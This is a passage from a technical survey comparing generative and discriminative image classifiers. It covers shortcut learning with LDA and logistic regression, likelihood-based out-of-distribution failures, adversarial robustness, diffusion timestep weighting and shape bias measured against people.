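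Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in their data, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group if the minority is rare enough, the shortcut is clean enough and there are enough noise features. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not help, because on separable data training still approaches the same max-margin classifier. Removing majority examples until the groups are equal in size helps, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut must then memorise half of the examples.

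### LDA on the same data

For the generative side, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA). With equally common labels, its weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average inputs under the two labels, and Σ is their shared covariance matrix. The analysis uses LDA rather than naive Bayes because LDA's predictions do not depend on the choice of axes.

In the main comparison, with d = 1,026, s = 0.15 and noise variance 0.36, the two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy. LDA was about as accurate on the minority group as on the majority, whereas logistic regression had a large gap between the two groups. Even with only 16 training examples, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut. Logistic regression put substantial weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, and it also put more weight on the noise than LDA did.

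With only 16 examples, far fewer than the number of features, the estimated covariance matrix is singular, so the formula above does not apply as written. Any LDA program needs an additional rule, such as a pseudo-inverse or shrinkage, and that rule may account for part of its behaviour on small samples.

Li and colleagues then raised s from 0.15 to 0.6 and repeated the comparison. LDA now did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in and out of distribution. This fits their idea that generative training favours consistently predictive features, since the core feature was no longer one.

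### What LDA computes with unlimited data

A large-sample calculation makes this explanation exact. The calculation is our own, not Li and colleagues', and it assumes far more examples than features.

1. Under y = +1, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature averages 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B. Under y = −1, both averages change sign.
2. Within a label, the core feature has variance s² and the spurious feature has variance B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². The features are independent given the label, so Σ is diagonal.
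3. Each weight is the difference in means divided by the variance. That gives 2/s² for the core feature, 1.6B/(0.36B²) = 4.44/B for the spurious feature and zero for the noise.

Write x for the value of the core feature. LDA's log-odds for y = +1 are then:

2x/s² + 4.44 if the spurious feature is B, or 2x/s² − 4.44 if it is −B

B cancels, so LDA's result does not depend on how prominent the background is. The core term is correct, but the spurious term is about twice as large as it should be, because the true odds are 0.9 to 0.1 and ln 9 is 2.20. LDA models a feature with two possible values as a bell curve. Under y = +1, that curve has mean 0.8B and standard deviation 0.6B, so −B is three standard deviations from the mean. LDA therefore treats a mismatched background as much stronger evidence against the label than it is.

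At s = 0.15 the mistake is harmless, because a typical core value of 1 contributes 2/0.0225 = 89 to the log-odds, far more than 4.44. At s = 0.6 the same value contributes only 5.6. A minority example with y = +1 then gets the right label only if 2x/s² exceeds 4.44, which requires x above 0.8. Since x has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, this happens 63% of the time. With the true log-odds of 2.20, x has to exceed only 0.40, which happens 84% of the time.

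| Classifier at s = 0.6 | Majority group | Minority group | In-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| LDA | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |
| Exact posterior | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |

The exact posterior is linear in the features, with weights 2/s² and 2.20/B, so logistic regression can represent it and will approach it as the data grow. LDA cannot approach it with any amount of data because its model is misspecified, which explains why the ranking reverses and why LDA does worse on both measures. A generative classifier that counted how often each background occurs under each label would get 2.20 and match the exact posterior.

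Even the exact posterior uses the shortcut, as it did for the cow-like shape on sand. Compared with using the core feature alone, this gains 2.3 points on average but loses 11 in the minority group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the in-distribution loss. When s = 0.15, the exact posterior rarely needs the background, and logistic regression does poorly because it has too few examples.

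LDA's error also depends on the strength of the correlation:

| How often the background matches the label | Log-odds in LDA | True log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 4.44 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 4.60 |

When a shortcut is weakly correlated with the label, the Gaussian assumption barely inflates the evidence it provides, but when the correlation is very strong, it inflates that evidence more than tenfold. This is a problem for the view that generative classifiers resist shortcuts. LDA prefers features that vary little within a label, which helps when the core feature is one of them, but a shortcut that almost always matches the label also has low variance.

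### The phase diagrams

Li and colleagues tested how general the pattern is by training both classifiers on 32 examples with d = 1,024, varying B and the noise variance for each of several values of s. For each combination, they recorded which method was more accurate in distribution and which was more accurate out of distribution. They call the resulting maps generalization phase diagrams.

| More accurate in distribution | More accurate out of distribution | Where this occurs |
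|---|---|---|
| LDA | LDA | Typically high noise variance |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Low noise variance |
| Logistic regression | LDA | Moderate noise variance with a strong enough shortcut |
| LDA | Logistic regression | Almost nowhere |

Memorisation explains most of the map. Larger noise values make each example easier to memorise, so logistic regression overfits and LDA does better both in distribution and under shift. When the noise is small, memorising is harder and logistic regression does better. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression overfits somewhat, and its reliance on the shortcut makes up for this in distribution but hurts it under shift. A larger B also makes the shortcut easier for logistic regression to use, while LDA's large-sample weights adjust for B. As s increases, LDA uses the shortcut and the noise more.

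Li and colleagues place their five real benchmarks on these diagrams. Waterbirds and the satellite images fall where the generative classifier does better on both counts. CelebA and CivilComments fall where the result is split, and the tumour slides are near the border between the two. But nobody knows how to measure B or the noise variance of a photograph, so they placed the benchmarks according to how the classifiers had performed. The diagrams were therefore used to describe the benchmark results, not to predict them.

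### A discriminative route to the same weights

When two labels are coded as +1 and −1, ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the features gives the same weights as LDA up to scale, even though least squares is a discriminative method and does not model the inputs. If the labels are equally common, the threshold is also the same. Treder (2018) sets out this known equivalence in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*.

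So the contrast between LDA and logistic regression is also a contrast between two losses. Because y² = 1, the squared error can be written in terms of the margin:

(y − w·x)² = (1 − y(w·x))²

This loss penalises margins above 1 as well as below it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, and the max-margin classifier only requires margins of at least 1. A classifier that relies on the background has large margins on the majority group and small or negative ones on the minority, so a loss that pulls every margin towards 1 discourages this reliance.

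*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* proves that, on very similar data, any linear classifier with the same margin on every training example puts all its weight on the core feature. The proof assumes that the core feature exactly equals the label and that there are fewer features than examples. In the paper's simulation of such data, with 300 features, 1,000 examples and B = 10, logistic regression scored below 40% on examples with the correlation reversed.

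In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) get much of LDA's benefit while keeping logistic regression. They first whiten the data, centring the features and transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Whitening requires no labels or knowledge of the shortcut, and it removes the advantage a feature gains merely from having large values. They also show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the sum of squared margins, subject to each margin being at least 1, so it favours even margins.

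The test of whitening used 1,000 examples, a shortcut five times the scale of the core feature, and the usual 90% correlation between shortcut and label. The shortcut varied slightly around its two values, and at test time it no longer predicted the label. Whitening gave logistic regression nearly perfect average and worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more, it was still much more accurate with whitening than without.

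They also derive the weights that the whitened max-margin classifier approaches as the examples and noise features grow in number, with more noise features than examples. For a standard deviation of 0.1 in both features, their formula gives a core weight of 0.973 and a spurious weight of 0.021, the latter multiplied by the spurious feature's scale. Least squares with unlimited data gives the same two numbers, and so does LDA up to scale. A discriminative classifier with suitable preprocessing can therefore end up with the weights that made LDA look robust. Like LDA, it would also favour low-variance features, with the same risk when the core feature is noisy.

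In Li and colleagues' measurements, LDA, a generative classifier, avoided the shortcut, while unwhitened logistic regression did not. But the comparison doesn't show that modelling the inputs caused the difference, because a method that never models them can produce the same boundary as LDA.

### Neural networks on Gaussian data

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative*, object to LDA for a different reason. They argue that LDA has an inherent advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions, because a closed-form formula gives its weights directly. Logistic regression has to search for its weights step by step and may stop at a poor boundary when there are few examples and many features. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of the training objective with the effect of the estimation method.

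The objection is partly right, because the estimation methods do differ, and with 16 examples that could matter a good deal. However, the two-valued shortcut violates LDA's assumptions in a way that makes LDA rely on the shortcut more. Logistic regression can't get stuck at a false minimum, since its loss is convex. On separable data it converges towards the max-margin classifier, and the memorisation table shows why that solution itself favours the shortcut.

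To remove the confound, Kasa and colleagues trained two neural networks by gradient descent on the same kind of data. The discriminative one was a plain network with 17,410 parameters. The generative one had 18,440 parameters and used a design from *MADE* (2015), short for Masked Autoencoder for Distribution Estimation. MADE is an autoregressive model for lists of numbers. Its masks set some connections to zero so that the prediction of each feature uses only earlier ones.

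Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and used the same optimiser. The main setting had only two noise features, and the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. As in Sagawa and colleagues' version, the spurious feature was Gaussian around one of two means. The out-of-distribution test left out the spurious feature.

The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while MADE, the generative network, learned a curved boundary biased towards the majority group. The discriminative network had better average and worst-group accuracy at every training-set size, and more data did not fully fix MADE's problems. With more noise features, up to 64, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. Making the core feature more informative helped the discriminative network but made little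 difference to MADE.

Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern with small transformers that treat each feature as a token. The discriminative version again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy than the autoregressive one. Both used the same backbone, but the discriminative version could attend to all features at once and predicted the label from their average representation. The autoregressive version could attend only to earlier features, predicted a Gaussian for each next feature and classified through Bayes' rule.

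They conclude that a generative classifier has to model every feature, including irrelevant ones and the shortcut, whereas a discriminative classifier can ignore features it does not need. Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that having to model everything gives generative classifiers their advantage.

The design has a weakness that resembles LDA's. Both generative networks output a single Gaussian for each feature, but given the label, the spurious feature has two peaks, one for each background. The networks are therefore misspecified for the feature that the experiment is about. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) notes that a model of this kind has only single-peaked conditional distributions, and that a stack of five can learn several peaks. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that such a model may learn a distribution in one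 order of the features and fail in another, but the order should not matter here because the features are independent given the label.

Misspecification alone cannot explain these results. The best single Gaussian for each feature has that feature's mean and variance under the label, so MADE would reproduce LDA if it had unlimited data and complete training. It would draw a straight boundary, put no weight on the noise, and improve as the core feature became more informative. Kasa and colleagues instead observed a curved boundary, a collapse under added noise, and no improvement with a more informative core feature. Those failures must come from limited data or from training that ended too soon.

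Early stopping is one possible cause of the gap. Training ended once validation accuracy had gone 50 epochs without improving. A discriminative network's loss is closely tied to accuracy, but a density model can keep getting better at modeling the noise for a long time without becoming more accurate. The validation data also contained the shortcut, so a network that had learned only the background would already score about 90% and might not improve for a while. Stopping based on likelihood rather than accuracy would show how much of the gap this explains.

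The two networks are also less closely matched in size than their parameter counts suggest, because MADE's 18,440 parameters include connections that its masks switch off. With 64 noise features, MADE has 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network has 25,346, so the counts are no longer close. Kasa and colleagues take this as evidence that a lack of capacity did not hold MADE back. That is reasonable, but a larger density model can also overfit more on the same data.

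They describe the 90% correlation as a stress test and expect a smaller gap at weaker correlations. Li and colleagues also used 90%, so the correlation does not explain why the two papers disagree, but the amount of noise might. With at most 64 noise features rather than about a thousand, the discriminative network had fewer it could use to memorise the training examples. Li and colleagues' own diagrams also show discriminative training doing better when noise is low. One could separate these explanations by giving MADE two-peaked outputs, training it until its likelihood stops improving, and comparing it with the discriminative network as the number of noise features rises past the number of examples.

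## Do likelihoods track object identity or low-level image statistics?

The Gaussian test data had at most about a thousand noise features. A photograph contains far more detail that is irrelevant to its label, and its likelihood depends on all of that detail.

### The label's share of the bits

A likelihood can be read as a file size, because a model that gives an image probability p could in principle compress it to −log₂ p bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. At 3 to 3.5 bits per number, typical of good models from around 2018, the image takes roughly 9,000 to 11,000 bits. Its label is one of ten, so the label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

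Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, use this arithmetic to explain why a good image model can be a poor classifier. A model that ignores how the label relates to the image and treats all ten labels as equally likely scores only those 3.3 bits worse. Spread over 3,072 numbers, that is 0.001 bits each, which would barely show in published results. A model that uses the label badly can score much worse, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

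They tested this with a version of Glow, a flow model. Flow models turn an image into random-looking numbers through invertible steps, so the image's exact density can be computed.

| Training objective | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bits per value on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 96.9% | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Likelihood plus a classification term | 99.0% | 83.2% | 3.54 |

Adding the classification term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 points but made the description of each image about 215 bits longer, some 65 times the information in the label. Maximizing likelihood alone would therefore favor the less accurate model.

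The arithmetic shows that the incentive to use the label is weak, but not that every generative model will fail to use it. In tests by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, DiT reached 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes, even though its training objective had no classification term.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and found that it assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They measured likelihood by how many bits per value the model needed for an image, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. If likelihood mostly measured whether an image shows the right kind of object, the house numbers should have been improbable.

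| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (the SVHN dataset) | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour | 0.589 |

The average house-number image takes about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 test image. That gap is about a thousand times the most that a CIFAR-10 label can contribute.

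An autoregressive model and a VAE also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to images like those they were trained on, as did Glow when it was trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not help. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

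### Variance, typical sets and complexity

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If the two datasets share a mean, a second-order approximation gives:

average log p on SVHN − average log p on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

Here each Σ is a covariance matrix, H is the curvature of the model's log density at the shared mean, and tr sums the diagonal entries. The curvature is negative near a peak, and the difference in variance is also negative, so the result is positive and the house numbers receive the higher likelihood.

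The same thing happens with a one-dimensional normal distribution. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it gives its own samples an average log density of −1.42 nats. Samples with half that standard deviation are closer to the peak and average −1.04 nats. Over 3,072 independent values, this difference adds up to about 1,660 bits.

The explanation also predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did for both datasets. But the derivation holds only near the mean, and Nalisnick and colleagues worked it out for a restricted version of Glow that stretches every image by the same amount.

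*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up by much the same group, argues that high density was the wrong thing to look for. If you draw 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the resulting point almost always lies about 55 units from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. Ordinary samples lie in a "typical set" away from this peak, while a flat grey image lies near the peak and resembles none of them. The group therefore tests whether likelihoods match those of ordinary data, rather than whether they are high. This test caught several of the datasets that plain likelihood had missed.

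Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame complexity instead: simple images are cheap to describe under almost any model. They estimate an image's complexity by compressing it with a general-purpose program and use the compressed size L(x) as a correction:

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The CIFAR-10 model encodes an image of a house number in few bits, but so does the compressor, so the image's advantage largely disappears. If the compressor is treated as a second, very generic image model, the score is a likelihood ratio. According to *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021), Ren and colleagues made a related correction for autoregressive models by accounting for background statistics.

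These explanations overlap a good deal, because smooth, low-contrast images have low variance, compress well, and have neighbouring pixels that are easy to predict from one another.

### What cancels when the image stays the same

A classifier never has to compare a house number with a frog. It compares one image under several labels. Split the image x into the object o and everything else, b. For labels A and B:

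log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = [log p(o|A) − log p(o|B)] + [log p(b|o,A) − log p(b|o,B)]

If the rest of the image does not depend on the label once the object is known, the second bracket is zero, no matter how many bits b takes to encode. Complexity also cancels, because Serrà and colleagues' correction subtracts the same L(x) from every label's score and so leaves their order unchanged. A model can therefore be very poor at detecting unfamiliar images and still classify familiar ones well.

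The terms do not cancel in the cow-and-camel case, because the background depends on the label. The second bracket then contains the shortcut, and an exact model would include it.

It can also fail because the model is inexact. Suppose an image takes 10,600 bits to describe, and the model's error in describing the background differs between two labels by 0.1% of that. This 10.6-bit difference is enough to multiply the odds by about 1,500. A model can therefore describe images extremely well by the usual standards and still have errors large enough to determine which label it chooses. Using one network for all labels, rather than a separate network for each, probably helps because many of its errors will be the same for every label.

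Recent autoregressive classifiers score an image by summing over its tokens, so each token's contribution can be examined separately. Sudakov and colleagues checked how often each token's likelihood, taken alone, favoured the right ImageNet class. Tokens in the centre of the image, where ImageNet's objects usually are, did best. Accuracy also rose as the model saw more of the image, up to about 70 of the 256 tokens, and then declined. Their explanation is that the model can predict a late token from its many visible neighbours, so it relies less on the label.

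They then left some tokens out of the sum. Dropping the last tokens reduced accuracy less than dropping the first, and with one of two tokenizers, accuracy was highest using only the first 200 or so. Under an exact likelihood, leaving out tokens could not improve accuracy on average, so the last 50 or so apparently contributed more error than evidence. With the other tokenizer, the classifier needed all 256 tokens to reach its best accuracy.

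Chen, Inouye and Gao map the same kind of evidence by comparing each image token's probability with and without the label. For a photograph of a little blue heron, the tokens that favoured "little blue heron" lay mostly on the bird. After they fine-tuned the model against wrong labels, the maps concentrated more on the relevant regions, which suggests that with likelihood training alone, some of the evidence lay outside those regions.

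### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

Adversarial attacks test the cancelling more severely, because an attacker searches for the pixel changes that disrupt it. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a generative classifier to withstand such attacks. They describe the aim in causal terms, saying that a model should learn that cats have four legs and two pointed ears, then check whether those features could have produced the image.

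Their model applies analysis by synthesis to handwritten digits:

1. Train a separate VAE on the images of each digit.
2. For a test image, search each VAE's latent space for the vector whose decoded picture fits best. The search tries 8,000 random vectors and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score each digit by a lower bound on its log-likelihood, which depends mainly on the squared distance between the test image and that best picture.

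The third step limits the effect of a small change to the image. Suppose the best picture of a 7 lies at distance 2 from the test image and the best picture of a 1 at distance 6. A change of length ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε. If we ignore a smaller term for how unusual the latent vector is, an attacker needs a change of length at least (6 − 2)/2 = 2 to make the model classify the 7 as a 1. This guarantee assumes that the search finds the best picture for each digit.

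Schott and colleagues attacked the model in many ways, including with a method designed around its structure. The model achieved state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST against changes to a few pixels, slight changes to all pixels, and changes of limited Euclidean length. Most of the successful attacks pushed the image towards one that a person would also find ambiguous between the original digit and the one the model mistook it for.

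Schott and colleagues, however, adjusted the likelihoods before using them to classify. For images far from any digit, every likelihood is tiny, but their ratios can still be enormous, so Bayes' rule may return a confident answer for noise. They added a constant to each exponentiated score to make such answers uncertain. In one version they also multiplied each digit's log-likelihood bound by its own factor, between 0.96 and 1.06, which they learned from the labels, so the separate models' scores were evidently not perfectly comparable.

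Fetaya and colleagues tested whether this kind of robustness also holds on CIFAR-10. They used Glow rather than VAEs and included the classification term because accuracy was too low without it. The classifier could also reject an image whose likelihood fell below a threshold. To get past both defences, they adapted the boundary attack, which starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image while the classifier still assigns the wrong label. Within the limits they set on how much an image could change, the attack never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

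To find out why, they blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST the likelihood dropped between the two originals, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10 all 1,179 pairs did, even though the threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images. The blended images were also slightly more likely on average than real ones. That fits the variance explanation, since an equal blend of two unrelated images has about half the variance of either.

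They suspected that the cause was the amount of variation unrelated to the class. Most of a digit's pixels are predictable once you know it is a 7, whereas a photograph of a cat can vary in the cat's position, pose and surroundings. To test this, they pasted MNIST digits onto grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still got 98% right, but blended images now had high likelihoods, just as on CIFAR-10. Since the digits were as easy to tell apart as before, the backgrounds must have caused the change. A model can therefore label images accurately without assigning low likelihoods to bad images, although it had done both on MNIST.

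Mislabelled images are hard to detect for the same reason. For a ten-class model to give the right label a probability of 99.999%, the image's log-likelihood under that label has to be only about 20 bits higher than under each other label. (Fetaya and colleagues give the difference as "about 6", which matches base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods vary by far more than that from one image to another, so a photograph of a frog labelled "truck" does not look like an outlier.

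A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues construct a case in which the model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution, yet an attacker can fool it on almost half of all inputs. The construction relies on high-dimensional geometry. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 takes up less than one part in ten trillion of a ball of radius 1.01, so a model can be badly wrong throughout the inner ball while barely lowering its average likelihood. But nearly every point in the larger ball is within 0.01 of the inner one. The example is artificial, but it shows that a good fit alone does not guarantee robustness.

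Diffusion classifiers have since done better on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined one with averaging over added noise. The resulting classifier was certified to answer correctly on 70.7% of 512 test images under any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5, almost four times the limit in Fetaya and colleagues' attacks.

### What the timestep weights change

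Diffusion classifiers also depart from the likelihood, since they usually do better with equal weights on all noise levels than with the variational bound's weights.

| Model and test images | Equal weights | Weights of the true bound |
|---|---|---|
| DiT, ImageNet | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| DiT, ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a standard network) | 30.2% | 24.9% |
| DiT, ObjectNet (objects in unusual views) | 33.9% | 24.7% |
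| SiT, ImageNet | 68.5% | 63.2% |

The DiT figures come from Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, who used 512 × 512 images. The SiT figures come from Sudakov and colleagues. SiT learns by flow matching, in which a network predicts the velocity that carries random noise towards an image.

Different noise levels test different abilities. With very little noise, the object is still clear and the network only has to separate the noise from fine texture, mostly using nearby pixels, so the label hardly helps. With extreme noise, almost nothing of the image remains for a label to match. In between, the outline is vague, and the label "Samoyed" helps the network fill it in. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified cats and dogs with a single noise level, accuracy peaked near the middle, at about timestep 500 of 1,000.

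Under a common linear noise schedule, the true bound weights an error at timestep 10, where there is little noise, about 13 times as heavily as one at timestep 500. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that these low-noise terms depend strongly on how complex the image is. The bound therefore gives the most weight to the part of the score that behaves like the likelihoods in the house-number experiment. Weighting all timesteps equally reduces the influence of fine detail.

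Because image complexity cancels when labels are compared, an exact model with unlimited noise draws would lose nothing by including the fine detail. Real networks make errors in that detail that differ slightly between labels, and a few hundred draws give a noisy estimate. The middle noise levels are not enough on their own, though, since Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues got better results from timesteps spread evenly over the whole range than from repeated draws around timestep 500.

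A rival explanation is that a classifier works best with the loss from its training, as Sudakov and colleagues suggest for their random-order model, but this can be at most part of the explanation. It fits DiT, which learned to predict noise under equal weights, but not SiT. SiT was trained on velocity errors, yet weights that correspond to flow matching gave only 57.6% on ImageNet, 11 points lower than equal weights on the noise error.

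The method of estimating a score also matters. Sudakov and colleagues evaluated a small random-order model with two estimators that have the same expected value. One scores every token in a random order, and the other hides random sets of tokens and scores the hidden ones. With 20 runs per label, the first reached 70.8% and the second 66.2%. With 60 runs the gap shrank to one point, so most of the original gap came from sampling error.

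The score that classifies well is therefore derived from the likelihood rather than equal to it, with weights and estimation methods that favour the parts of the image where the label matters. Arguments about the exact p(x|y), including those about causal direction, do not automatically apply to such a score. A model that generates better images also does not necessarily give a better score. Sudakov and colleagues compared two sizes of LlamaGen, an autoregressive image generator. The larger model had a better FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (2.62 versus 3.80, where lower is better), but it was less accurate as a classifier (55.9% versus 64.0%).

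## Do diffusion-based classifiers recognise objects as people do?

People name most objects by their shape. From about the age of two, children who learn the name "dax" for a new object extend it to other things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture, as Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) describe in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. Image classifiers seemed to rely on texture instead. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and convolutional networks pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat" and the networks "elephant".

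### Shape bias and error consistency

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which keeps the content of one photograph and repaints it with the texture of another. They used 160 photographs for shape and 48 for texture, from 16 everyday categories, and made 1,280 images, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

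shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Suppose a model classifies 1,200 such images and names the shape on 300, the texture on 200 and something else on 700. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 60%. A second model that names the shape on 720 and the texture on 480 has the same shape bias, even though the first model named neither the shape nor the texture on more than half the images.

Error consistency measures whether two classifiers, such as a person and a model, fail on the same images. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

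κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 70, unrelated errors would leave both right on 56 images and both wrong on 6, so p_exp is 0.62. If they are actually both right on 62 and both wrong on 12, p_obs is 0.74 and κ is (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same images.

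When the model and the person have the same accuracy, a κ of 0.3, for example, is what one would see if the model copied the person's result on 30% of the images and responded independently on the rest. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove this interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

### Cue conflict and attribute binding

Clark and Jaini tested Imagen and Stable Diffusion on cue-conflict images and reported shape accuracy, the share of all images that a model classifies by shape. Imagen scored 84.4% and Stable Diffusion 72.5%. CLIP scored 51.6%, and ViT-22B, a discriminative network with 22 billion parameters, scored 68.7%.

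Jaini and colleagues later measured the shape bias of the same models. Combining the two papers gives a rough breakdown of all the answers, assuming that both used the same images and categories:

| Model | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 84% | 1% | 15% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 5% | 22% | 93% |
| CLIP, one caption wording | 52% | 13% | 35% | 80% |

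The share of images in which Imagen identifies the shape is 33 percentage points higher than CLIP's. Only about 12 of those points come from giving fewer texture answers. The other 21 come from giving fewer answers that match neither shape nor texture, which the shape bias measure leaves out.

Clark and Jaini also tested attribute binding, the ability to connect a property with the right object. They used computer-drawn scenes of two objects, such as a yellow sphere and a grey cube, and had each model choose between two captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

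| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a colour that is in the scene | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| Match colours to shapes, caption describes both objects | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Match sizes to shapes, caption describes both objects | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Match positions to shapes, caption describes both objects | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| Pick the colour of one shape, caption describes only that object | 73% | 59% | 53% |

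CLIP could identify which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Imagen often matched colours to objects correctly when the caption described both objects. When the caption described only one, Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object. Clark and Jaini suggest that a caption containing the colour of a large region helps the network remove heavy noise, even if the caption gives that colour to the wrong shape. The wrong caption then gets a better denoising score because its colour matches more pixels.

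Imagen's advantage may come partly from its text encoder, a language model called T5. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder and still did better than CLIP at matching colours to shapes, so the encoder is probably not the whole explanation.

### Three generators, 17 datasets and 90 people

Jaini and colleagues made a much broader comparison using model-vs-human, a public collection of 17 datasets with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve of the datasets distort photographs, for example with blur, noise or rotation, usually at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and the cue-conflict images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories.

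The generative classifiers were Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model from Google. Jaini and colleagues compared them with 52 discriminative models from the collection, as well as CLIP and three versions of ViT-22B. The human averages for accuracy and error consistency below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

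| | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 caption wordings | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Individual people had shape biases between 92% and 99%. All three generators fell within that range, and no discriminative model in the comparison did. Parti is not a diffusion model, so a high shape bias does not require diffusion, although Jaini and colleagues suspect that the noise in diffusion training contributes to it.

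The other two columns separate the two kinds of classifier much less clearly. Parti was about as accurate as a ResNet-50, and ViT-22B was more accurate than any of the generators. Imagen had the highest error consistency, but Stable Diffusion only equalled ViT-22B, and CLIP scored higher than both Stable Diffusion and Parti. The claim that generative classifiers make human-like errors therefore depends mostly on Imagen. The evidence is better for the cue-conflict images alone, where the generators' errors were more like people's than like those of the discriminative models.

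All three generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They were also poor at drawing rotated objects from prompts such as "an upside-down image of a dog", so the weakness seems to lie in what the models have learned about images, not just in how they classify.

Imagen also did badly on high-pass images, which keep edges and fine detail but lose the broad areas of light and dark. Stable Diffusion and Parti did better. Jaini and colleagues attribute this to the timestep weights, which affect Imagen differently because it works on pixels while Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. Imagen's small input is another possible cause, since shrinking a picture to 64 × 64 pixels removes much of the detail that high-pass filtering leaves.

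### Ambiguous pictures

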